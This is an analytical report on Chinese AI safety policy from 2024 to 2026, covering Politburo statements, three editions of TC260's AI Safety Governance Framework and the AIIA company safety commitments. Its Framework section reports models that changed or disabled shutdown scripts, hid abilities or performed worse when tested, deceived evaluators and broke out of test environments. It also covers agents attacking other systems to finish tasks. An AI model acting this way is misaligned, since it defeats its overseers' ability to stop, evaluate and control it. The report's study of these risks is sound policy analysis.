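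An official study guide, translated in part by the Washington think tank CSIS as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, explained the sentence to Party members. Two publishing houses produced it, one under the Party's propaganda department and one under its personnel department. Question 97 is about why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety, and the guide gives three reasons. First, AI is developing quickly and may disrupt jobs, law, ethics, privacy and international relations. Second, high-quality growth requires officials to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to give up growth "at the expense of safety" (以牺牲安全为代价). Third, China needs such a system to take part in, and lead, global AI governance.

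In its second reason, the guide concedes that safety can conflict with some kinds of growth, which is unusually direct for a Party text. The third reason concerns China's standing abroad. The guide mentions American standards, European regulation and the Bletchley summit, then calls on China to offer its own solutions and oppose technological "walled gardens". Apart from the usual formula that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", its answer contains nothing on the dangers that worried the scientists at Bletchley, such as biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control.

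TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework seven weeks after the decision came out. China Media Project (2024) treated the framework as an early sign of what the promised oversight system might look like. The committee had probably started drafting before the plenum, so the decision may have given existing work more authority rather than prompted it.

Scholars also used the sentence to press their own priorities. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, predicted that AI safety would be a "key area of work for the next five years" because the plenum had included it. The essay called for safeguards against the use of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it also counted developing AI more slowly than other countries as a security risk. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security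 Regulator System in China* (Zhang and Li, 2025), by two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, described the oversight system as also a way to remove institutional obstacles and release new sources of economic growth.

### Davos and the emergency plans of early 2025

On January 21, 2025, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, and heads the Party's commission on science and technology. He told the foreign audience that unchecked competition between countries over AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely and visible danger that people neglect. He promised that China would not engage in "reckless international competition". He also compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver cannot confidently accelerate on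 a highway without them.

*AI Safety in China #19* (2025), from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, described the speech as a sign of growing concern. Concordia noted that senior officials seldom call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that in finance, concrete government action had tended to accompany the term. The comparison with finance is imperfect because Chinese regulators can order Chinese banks to lend less, but no Chinese agency can make American companies slow down. Ding's promise also included no test for compliance, so a foreign government could not have shown that China had broken it. His warning suited Beijing's campaign against export controls, since Washington's restrictions were the obvious example of the rivalry he was criticizing.

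Three weeks later, Xi sent another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris AI summit as his special representative, a higher level of representation than China had at Bletchley. China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain declined. The statement was mostly about the benefits of AI, so China gave up little by signing it, but the contrast with Washington was useful to Beijing.

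The most practical changes that winter were in domestic documents. On February 25, the authorities released a revised national emergency response plan, the general plan for preventing, handling and recovering from major disasters. It replaced one from 2005, and its list of risks for officials to monitor now includes AI safety, next to animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, at a Politburo study session on public safety, Xi grouped AI with disasters, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, which closely matches the list in item 51 of the plenum decision. He wanted officials to prevent harm in all these areas instead of reacting to it.

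These two texts matter because few foreigners were likely to read them. The leadership did not need to add AI to a plan for Chinese emergency officials just to look responsible abroad. Still, the addition was small. It required officials to watch for AI dangers, but Concordia AI found that detailed measures for the most advanced models had not yet been issued.

Technical bodies were already working out some of the detail. In January, TC260's draft standards plan proposed new standards on loss of control and safety tests. In March, a committee under the industry ministry, MIIT, issued a draft guide to standards on subjects such as risk classification and the safety of AI agents, which it hoped to finish in two to three years. For the first time, the economic planning ministry, the NDRC, mentioned building safety and ethics into AI research in its annual report to the legislature. The government's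 work report that month promoted large models and robots but did not mention AI safety.

### Two Politburo sessions on technology

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on one policy problem, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. The public usually sees only a summary of the speech. The session on April 25, 2025, was the first on AI since 2018.

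Xi's wording on risk at this session was more specific than the plenum's. He called for systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Xinhua's summary, he did not name a responsible agency, give a date, or describe what an early warning system should detect. An agency could therefore satisfy the wording either by tracking deepfake fraud or by testing whether new models can help someone build a weapon.

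Some of this language, on monitoring risks, appeared within six months in Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law. Singer and colleagues thought the April speech might reflect the influence of the scientists behind China's safety network. That is plausible, since several of these scientists advise the government, but the public summary does not identify who suggested the passage.

On January 30, 2026, the Politburo met to study "future industries". Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, MIIT's research institute, gave the lecture. Xi's list of priority fields included quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines. In the last of his five points, he repeated the April formula on monitoring, warning and response. He then told officials to prepare for "new types of risk",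 which the full Chinese text lists as loss of control of technology, breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

Those words were not public in January. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) translates the summary that Xinhua published the next day, which has only "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险) in place of the list. The speech itself appeared in the Party journal *Qiushi* on June 1, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

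Xi was speaking of future technologies as a group, so the remark could apply to engineered microbes as well as language models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, makes this point in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. She says Xi's first known warning specifically about losing control of AI came in his Shanghai speech in July 2026. Weeks earlier, Premier Li Qiang had told the "Summer Davos" conference that the world risked "losing control" of frontier technology, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*.

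Technical experts at TC260 used the idea well before either leader, and more than a year before the general secretary. TC260's first Framework, in September 2024, mentioned AI that might seek power and compete with humans for control. Ideas in Chinese policy can therefore also move upward, through lecturers, advisers and draft standards, which is missing from the usual account of a top leader setting a goal and the bureaucracy working out the details. Once a leader adopts an idea, it is safer for other officials to use.

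### How a phrase guides ministries

After a leader adopts a phrase, the Party spreads it through its study system. In a notice, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) assigned the April session as required reading for all staff and students in May. The headline of that reading calls for self-reliance, a focus on applications, and "healthy and orderly development". The optional readings included an essay by the computer scientist Wen Gao on seizing the historic opportunity of AI.

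The phrase gives ministries permission to work on AI safety and puts pressure on them to do so. For example, an official at the CAC might want developers to test whether their models can help users make biological weapons. Before July 2024, colleagues at an economic ministry could have objected that the problem was invented and that testing would slow Chinese companies down. Afterward, the official could cite a decision of the Central Committee. Senior officials may also ask what the CAC has done about AI safety, and a draft standard is a good answer.

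But the official could not tell from the phrase which models need the test, what result should stop a release, or who decides if the CAC and the NDRC disagree. Xi acknowledged the last problem in January 2026, when he warned against policies coming from too many departments (政出多门) and asked for better coordination between ministries. None of the leaders' statements in these years set a threshold, such as a level of cyberattack ability above which a developer must hold a model back. Agencies have to negotiate any such limits themselves, and they can choose not to set them.

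### Safety as a brief addition

Skeptics can point out that the leaders gave little space to risk. In Xinhua's summary of the April 2025 session, only one of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech is mainly about risk. The others cover chips and software, industry, data, talent and cooperation with poorer countries. The January 2026 speech, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), is more lopsided. In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, Xi calls for "extraordinary measures" to solve "chokepoint" problems, the usual term for technologies that foreign governments can cut off. Loss of control takes up four Chinese characters near the end.

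The leadership's growing attention to technology has mostly focused on catching up. When *Qiushi* published the speech, the science minister wrote an accompanying essay titled *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance in Science and Technology* (Yin, 2026). Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) likewise described the session as devoted to technological breakthroughs. By Trivium's count, about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have dealt with technology, up from around 15 percent between 2018 and 2023.

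Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's collection that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or give it a "dutiful nod". She connects the change since then to the rivalry with the United States. While Chinese models lagged, leaders thought the dangers of the most advanced systems were distant and that regulating applications was enough. As the models approached the frontier, those dangers became more relevant to China, and talking about them became more useful to its aim of leading internationally. Lu leaves open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

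The plenum's half sentence mattered more than its length suggests. It led officials and scholars to publish explanations and proposals, and the same category of risk later appeared in the national emergency plan. The phrase recurred in several domestic texts over 18 months, so it was more than a courtesy to foreigners. Yet none of these texts called for ministries to accept slower development in exchange for safety. The study guide, which explained policy rather than setting it, came closest.

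The editing of the January 2026 summary fits the skeptical reading better than the view that safety talk was mainly for show. A government trying to impress foreigners would have publicized its leader's warning about loss of control, but state media left it out for four months. The most likely explanation is that the editors did not consider it the main news. Xi had raised the risk privately with the Politburo, which suggests that he took it seriously enough to mention, while state media used the summary to tell the rest of the country to concentrate on building the industries.

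## Three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

Party leaders told officials to watch for AI risks but left it to others to decide which ones. The fullest list is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024. It covers faults in AI models, ways people can misuse them and effects on society, and suggests responses. TC260 has revised the list twice, and comparing the editions shows which dangers Chinese experts came to take more seriously and where they still had few answers.

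### Who writes it, and for whom

All three editions appeared during the CAC's annual Cybersecurity Week, but the drafters changed. CNCERT, the national emergency response center, led work on the second edition, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the official announcement. For the third, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two other bodies first, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology center. Research institutes and companies also took part.

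The Framework is not binding, but Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) has excerpts from the interview. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster.

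Sheehan and Singer concluded that the second edition was written mainly for a domestic audience. This matters because a Framework written mainly for foreigners would reveal less about what Chinese officials believe. TC260 had tied the first edition to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and both editions came with official English translations, which suggests a foreign audience. But the first edition had already led to Chinese standards, and the CAC released the second at a domestic event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different AI initiative.

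The third edition supports their conclusion. The CAC again launched it at Cybersecurity Week, this time in the eastern city of Jinan, though it too has an English translation. Much of the advice in the Framework would also be odd in a document for diplomats. The first edition, for example, includes advice to government offices and operators of critical infrastructure to use strong passwords and back up their data.

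### From a risk to a response

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) begins with principles and then describes 26 risks in two classes. Inherent risks, such as false output, poisoned training data and software flaws, come from the technology. Application risks, such as fraud, cyberattacks and discrimination, come from its use. The framework then sets out technical countermeasures, broader governance measures, and guidelines for developers, service providers and users. A table at the end matches risks to responses.

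The entry on weapons shows how these parts fit together. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill people need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In its technical countermeasures, it told developers to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training data and to get better at tracing how customers use AI. In its governance measures, it called for grading AI systems, testing them according to their risk, and registering those whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should test their models regularly and service providers should report safety incidents to the authorities.

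The sequence is sensible, but it omits the hardest decisions. A developer would need to know which biology papers count as sensitive, since many are also useful for medicine. Officials would need a figure for the registration threshold, and someone would have to decide which test results should stop a release.

In the second edition, TC260 kept this structure and added a third class, derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) lists examples such as falling demand for labor, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on humanlike products. Geopolitechs attributes all three classes to the first edition, but that edition has only two. TC260 also rearranged the guidelines to follow an AI system from research to daily use instead of addressing one group of readers at a time. Geopolitechs counts more than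 30 measures in the new guidelines. The first edition already had 35, so TC260 mainly changed their order and detail.

The table compares the three editions on the points that matter most for advanced AI.

| Point | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last of 26 risks, presented as a future danger | Also a governing principle | Principle kept; deception and refusal of shutdown appear among model faults |
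| Open-weight models | Open source is a remedy for supply problems | A source of risk, including "malicious models" | Weaknesses of open and closed models side by side |
| Risk grading | A proposal to grade AI systems | Three criteria and five levels | Same three criteria, with responses to match the risk |
| Agents | No category | No separate category | Own category and a nine-page appendix |
| Catastrophic risk | Weapons misuse, without the word "catastrophic" | A fuller account of how AI could spread weapons knowledge | A call to study shared norms for catastrophic risks |

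### Loss of control

The Framework has covered loss of control since the first edition, although some press accounts credit the third with introducing it. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It listed this last in a group of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It offered only two technical countermeasures for that group. Developers should filter data and check output to prevent discrimination, and AI systems in key sectors should have emergency controls. Only the emergency controls could help against an AI system that copies itself, and only while people could still reach the system.

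The second edition made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's governing principles and added an appendix on trustworthy AI, which begins with human control. According to the passage Sheehan and Singer quote, people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically, and one-click controls for human operators. It also wrote that sudden, unexpected leaps in machine intelligence "cannot be excluded".

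Jiang reports commentaries by two Chinese scholars who explained the change to domestic readers. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which he called a "major leap". Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology said the new principle was meant to guard against runaway risks to human survival. Both scholars promote the document more than they examine it, and neither had an obvious reason to criticize it. Still, the CAC was willing to publish an explanation that put humanity's long-term survival alongside its more usual concerns of national security and social stability.

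A one-click control works only if the AI system does not interfere with it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) addresses this problem in a new entry on models that behave unexpectedly. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take permissions or resources without authorization, and bypass security measures. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities, or refuse users' instructions.

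A box in the text describes such behavior, citing industry reports without naming any models. Some models reportedly kept working after users told them to stop, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better result. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolated environments and entered real outside systems. The box shows that the drafters followed this research and accepted it as a reason for concern. TC260 was relying on other people's findings, so the box is not evidence that Chinese laboratories had seen the same behavior.

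TC260 places this entry among inherent model risks, next to false output. In 2024 it wrote that loss of control might happen "in the future". By 2026 it treated some of the behavior that could lead to loss of control as a fault in existing products, but it kept complete escape from human control among the derivative risks.

The box also says that deception makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is a problem for the whole Framework because many of its responses depend on tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good result proves little about how it will behave in a hospital or a bank. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the planned checks in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on the website of China's national radio, CNR. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results, and regulators would carry out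 spot checks. Li also wants testers to keep changing the content and setting of their tests. That should make the tests harder to recognize, but a model that fools a company's own testers might also fool the outside bodies and regulators.

TC260 also writes in the preface that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimize and repeatedly improve themselves. It says that whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). The concern is that each generation of AI could help build the next one faster than people can check it. The wording is cautious, and a call for vigilance does not itself create a safeguard. But the subject's inclusion is notable because readers use an official preface to learn what the drafters consider new and important.

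In the third edition's principle on loss of control, the requirement that AI always remain under human control repeats Xi's 2023 initiative, and the system of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response comes from the Politburo session of April 2025. Using the leaders' words gives TC260's work more authority.

Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A Chinese official could therefore want reliable shutdown controls for the same reasons as a scientist in London, and also to protect the Party's power.

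### Weapons knowledge and open-weight models

The second edition explained the weapons risk better than the first but added little to the countermeasures. TC260 wrote that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some AI systems can also retrieve documents while they answer. Terrorists, it warned, could use both the knowledge and the retrieval. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern training gives models knowledge with military uses. The countermeasure they quote, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, was already in the 2024 text in almost the same words.

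That countermeasure also doesn't address retrieval. A model that never saw a dangerous paper in training could still find it through a search tool and explain it to the user. Developers would have to restrict what the system can retrieve, make it refuse some requests, and then test whether those defenses work against people who repeatedly try to get around them.

The third edition's opening principles call for studying "consensus norms" for AI's catastrophic risks (人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则), but do not commit anyone to adopting them. The principles also include threats to human survival and development among the dangers that require timely action. The equivalent passage in 2024 listed only threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights.

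TC260's treatment of open-weight models changed more. In 2024 it recommended open-source AI as a way to diversify supply, and warned only in general terms that flaws in a foundation model could pass to products built on it. According to Sheehan and Singer, the second edition was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 wrote that such models could spread defects to many products and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. It proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread, which can detect inherited flaws but cannot stop criminals from retraining a model. Sheehan and Singer found this response unsatisfying.

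In the third edition, TC260 compares open and closed models. People can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot update every copy. A closed model's developer alone designs its safeguards, which outsiders have difficulty auditing and users cannot adapt to their own needs. Both criticisms are reasonable. The comparison also suits China, because several of its leading developers publish their weights while the strongest American models are closed. It lets TC260 admit a serious weakness in open models without conceding that the American approach is safer.

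The third edition also sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models, according to the interviewer in the Chinese version of Wen's television interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Because the framework is not binding, these red lines can restrain someone only if a law or contract forbids the same conduct. They have even less effect on users outside China, where many people download Chinese models.

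### Agents and robots

The most visible addition in 2026 concerns agents. Wen told state television that AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what an agent does online can now have effects in the physical world. The third edition gives agents their own category with four kinds of risk:

- An agent may have too much access, or an attacker may steal its credentials, so that it carries out operations nobody authorized.
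- It may misunderstand what the user wants, drift from the task or let an attacker replace its goal.
- It may rely on a tool that someone has tampered with, or on false data that the tool returns.
- It may store false or private information in its memory, which can distort later decisions or leak.

The longest of the three appendices, at nine pages, provides a risk management framework for agents. TC260 had also published a 90-page report on agent safety that identified 11 threats and a response to each. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, Concordia AI found that the report dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though limits on autonomy and mechanisms for human intervention suggested some concern about loss of control. The CAC's agent guidelines of May 2026 had a similar mix.

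The third edition also has a category for robots and other embodied intelligence. TC260 mentions surgery, factories and transport, where a false output can injure someone. It also warns about groups of machines. One faulty robot in an automated warehouse might pass its error to the others until the whole site stops.

In its entry on cyberattacks, TC260 writes that an agent may decide on its own to attack another computer system because doing so would help it finish a legitimate task. This case does not fit well into the usual distinction between misuse and loss of control. Nobody has asked the agent to do harm, so screening users for bad intentions would not help. Protection would depend on limiting what the agent can reach and noticing quickly when it exceeds those limits.

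### Grading one risk

In 2024 TC260 proposed grading AI systems but gave no method. The second edition introduced one, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes for European companies. The method grades a system by what people use it for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. The five levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

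The first agent risk is too much access. For example, a clinic might use an agent to fill in its appointment calendar. The agent follows fixed steps, and a receptionist approves each change. If the agent uses its extra access to move an appointment, a patient may come on the wrong day. The table changes one criterion at a time and gives a plausible level for each case.

| Change to the agent | Why the risk rises | Plausible level |
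|---|---|---|
| None: calendar only, one clinic | Mistakes are cheap and staff see them | Low |
| Use: it can also reach drug orders | A wrong order could injure a patient | Moderate |
| Intelligence: it plans and acts without approval | Staff have fewer chances to catch an error | Considerable |
| Scale: a thousand hospitals use it | One flaw could alter orders everywhere at once | Major or extremely serious |

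The clinic's calendar might need only narrower access and a record of changes. For the agent in a thousand hospitals, a regulator could ask for human approval of every drug order, outside testing and a way to stop all copies at once. Wen called this approach a dynamic balance, in which safety requirements rise and fall with the risk. It avoids imposing heavy rules on small, harmless products.

The levels in the table are judgments, and another reader could reasonably move some of them up or down. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the system to their own fields, and Sheehan and Singer found the system still rather general. A health regulator and a transport regulator could therefore give similar agents different grades. A company would also have an incentive to understate how capable or widely used its product is.

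The method has a larger weakness for the most advanced models. Two of its three criteria concern how people use a system, and the national standard that TC260 invited organizations to help draft is about grading AI *applications*. A very capable model that its developer has so far used only for internal research would score high on intelligence, but it would have few users and no public application. It might still already be able to deceive its evaluators or escape a test environment.

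The first edition's registration proposal was better suited to that case because it would cover systems above a capability threshold whether or not the public could use them. TC260 did not say where the threshold should be or how to measure reasoning capacity, which is difficult because test scores quickly become outdated. Without a number, the proposal could not require any developer to register.

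### Innovation first, and export controls as a safety risk

The Framework's principles open with two aims that can conflict. In the third edition, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and then calls preventing safety risks the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). The first edition has the same pair, so innovation kept its place even as concern about loss of control grew. TC260 does not explain in either edition which aim should prevail when a safety test would delay a valuable product, so officials on either side of such a dispute can quote the Framework in support.

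Supporters of the Framework deny that there is much of a conflict. Wen argues that innovation without safety could become destructive. Li points to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try new products under supervision and can make and correct mistakes. These arguments work best for harms that people can notice and repair. If a model has helped someone make a pathogen, or has copied itself beyond its owner's reach, the mistake may be impossible to correct.

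Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice, but that the detailed work on countermeasures might add substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly thought that by early 2026 officials had moved AI safety much higher on the agenda, with the second edition as one sign, but had not yet made up their minds about it.

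The Framework also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. In the third edition, TC260 writes that certain countries use technology monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain, which threatens supplies of chips, software, tools and services. TC260 does not name the United States, but U.S. chip controls are the obvious target. The Framework classifies this risk as inherent to AI, along with false output and models that refuse to shut down.

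The complaint was in the first edition too, in a milder form. The English text of 2024 says that certain countries "may" use such measures, while the third edition presents the restrictions as fact and adds services to the list of threatened supplies. The addition may reflect a worry about losing access to foreign cloud computing or AI models, though the text does not explain it. The first edition also tells Chinese companies to obey export control requirements when they provide models or algorithms abroad, so TC260 does not object to export controls in general.

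Because *anquan* means security as well as safety, there is a case for counting supply disruptions as a safety risk. A hospital that depends on a foreign AI service could be in trouble if the supplier suddenly withdrew it, or if the hospital could no longer get security updates. But the remedies TC260 suggested in 2024 included joint development of AI chips and software and a wider range of suppliers, which are also aims of China's industrial policy. On this reading of *anquan*, building a domestic chip industry counts as a safety measure, and American controls make China less safe even if they slow the development of dangerous models.

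This entry is the clearest sign of the rivalry in the Framework, but it is only one of 26 in the first edition, and the rivalry cannot explain the material on deception, weapons or shutdown. TC260 also draws attention to the weaknesses of the open models that Chinese companies publish, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted only to attack American policy.

### What has become a standard

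The Framework has already led to the labeling standards and will probably lead to the grading standard next. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organizations to help write the grading standard ten days after releasing the Framework's second edition. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety, which gives this work a permanent place in the committee.

Industry bodies may prepare some of the later standards. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CNR that associations could collect case studies, pass on incident reports and write standards for their own members. Some of those standards could later become industry or national ones. Companies would then supply much of the technical knowledge and influence how strict the requirements are.

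China has developed standards faster for familiar harms than for new dangers. The January 2025 standards plan included work on frontier risks, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security, ready a few months later, still dealt with current harms. Drafting had begun in 2024, so those standards could not have reflected the Framework's second or third edition. Still, an idea can take years to become part of a test that companies have to pass. By September 2026, loss of control had been in the Framework for two years, and the chatbot standard still had no category for it.

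The Framework cannot fill that gap. It sets no penalties, and its call to study norms for catastrophic risks does not require a developer to withhold a model that can resist shutdown or help make a weapon.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology center, which helped draft the third edition, told CNR that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He did not mention tests for models that deceive their evaluators.

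## The company safety commitments of December 2024

TC260's Framework was only advisory for developers. On December 24, 2024, three months after its first edition came out, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance (AIIA) is an industry body founded in 2017 that works under the guidance of the industry ministry, MIIT. Concordia AI described the pledge as Chinese industry's strongest collective position on AI safety to date. Its six commitments resemble those made by a mostly foreign group of companies at a summit in Seoul seven months earlier. However, the companies in Seoul also promised to decide in advance which risks would make them withhold a model.

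### Who signed

The AIIA's list uses registered names, which hide some familiar developers. In the English text, DeepSeek appears as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". The 17 companies were:

- large technology groups: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business
- startups that build language models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI
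- older AI companies: 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- state telecom companies: China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom
- the cybersecurity company 360

The most notable company that did not sign was Moonshot, the startup behind the Kimi models. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, named Moonshot and DeepSeek as developers whose reasoning models competed with OpenAI's o1. The model startups StepFun and Baichuan did not sign either. ByteDance signed only through Volcano Engine, so it is unclear whether the promises cover research teams elsewhere in the group.

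By January 2026 the number of signatories had risen to 22, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute. CAICT does not name the five new signatories in the report.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Electronic Specifier's *Tech companies agree safety commitments on development of AI* lists one Chinese company, Zhipu. The organizers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer does not think their absence necessarily meant a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). All three Chinese signatories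 had also signed the AIIA pledge.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out three outcomes for companies: managing the risks of their most capable models, being accountable for doing so, and being open with outsiders about their methods. Each company agreed to assess its models for potential harms and set thresholds at which those harms become "intolerable". *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) summarized the promise as not developing or deploying a system if the company cannot reduce its risks enough. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would meet these commitments.

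Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. A company that follows the Seoul text has already written down whether such help is intolerable. If it is, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and withholds the model if they fail. A company that follows the AIIA text has also tested the model and has a process for handling the risks it finds, but none of the six commitments obliges it to delay the release.

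### The six commitments compared

| Subject | AIIA, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and risk management | Name a responsible leader, set up specialist teams, define "realistic" risk baselines | Assign roles and resources, define intolerable risks, publish a safety framework |
| Red-team testing | Test before each release or update, with priority for reasoning and for uses such as healthcare, finance and law | Test for severe threats |
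| Data security | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt business data and limit access to it | No comparable list |
| Infrastructure security | Monitor hardware and software, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents | Protect unreleased model weights from theft |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Similar, with stated exceptions and more detail for governments |
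| Frontier safety research | Study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Study the risks that frontier models pose to society |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific clause |
| Stopping a model | No promise | No development or deployment if risks stay above the threshold |

The "realistic" baselines in the first commitment are the closest the AIIA came to thresholds. Each company sets its own, and the text does not link them to release decisions. The safety teams may also have little power. CAICT reports that large companies usually put AI safety in one business unit, which struggles to coordinate researchers, lawyers and IT staff across the whole group.

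The clause on open-source models has no equivalent in the Seoul commitments, and it matters more in China because DeepSeek and several other signatories publish their weights. But the AIIA did not explain what measures would be appropriate. A developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so any useful measure has to come before release.

Red-team testers attack a model as a malicious user might. Singer writes that an earlier DeepSeek model reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. Red-team testing ought to find such a fault. The AIIA's priorities are mostly about whether a model is reliable at work, and they do not mention weapons or cyberattacks. Reliability is also a problem. In tests that CAICT describes, language models produced false output more than 10 percent of the time, a rate that would be dangerous in a hospital.

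The Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure than the Seoul signatories did. Most of these promises concern security rather than safety, and they apply mainly to systems the company runs itself. CAICT gives the example of Ollama, a tool for running models on private computers. When people used it to run DeepSeek, it opened a connection by default that required no authentication, so strangers could reach the model remotely. Promises about DeepSeek's own servers would not have protected these installations.

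Companies that signed the Seoul commitments may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In return, they should give more information to trusted actors such as their home governments and involve outsiders in assessing risks, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The AIIA pledge has no such exceptions, but it is less specific about what companies must reveal and does not provide for outside assessors. Chinese regulators can already demand some of this information under the generative AI measures.

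### Revision and disclosure in 2025 and 2026

Within weeks, CAICT asked the companies that had signed to report by March 15, 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. Concordia AI reports that CAICT encouraged signatories to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred to two American company policies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies call for stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities.

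In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, which the AIIA collected on a website. The companies chose what to disclose, and the practices covered areas such as team structures, risk baselines, red-team methods and emergency plans. On average, each company disclosed fewer than three practices for six commitments, although one practice can serve more than one commitment.

The same month, CAICT and other institutions presented a revised text at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They issued it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a new network that represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reposted CAICT's announcement with the full text in Chinese and English. The revision added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, under which companies would share their experience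 of assessing and preventing risks. It also expanded the sixth to cover the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios".

The 2025 version also drops the sixth commitment's research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, the only wording in the 2024 pledge that came near loss of control. CAICT's announcement mentions the additions but not this deletion. The drafters still seem to have been concerned about the subject, since CAICT's report of January 2026 discusses OpenAI models that resisted shutdown in experiments. But the companies' promises on loss of control became weaker while TC260's advice on it was getting stronger.

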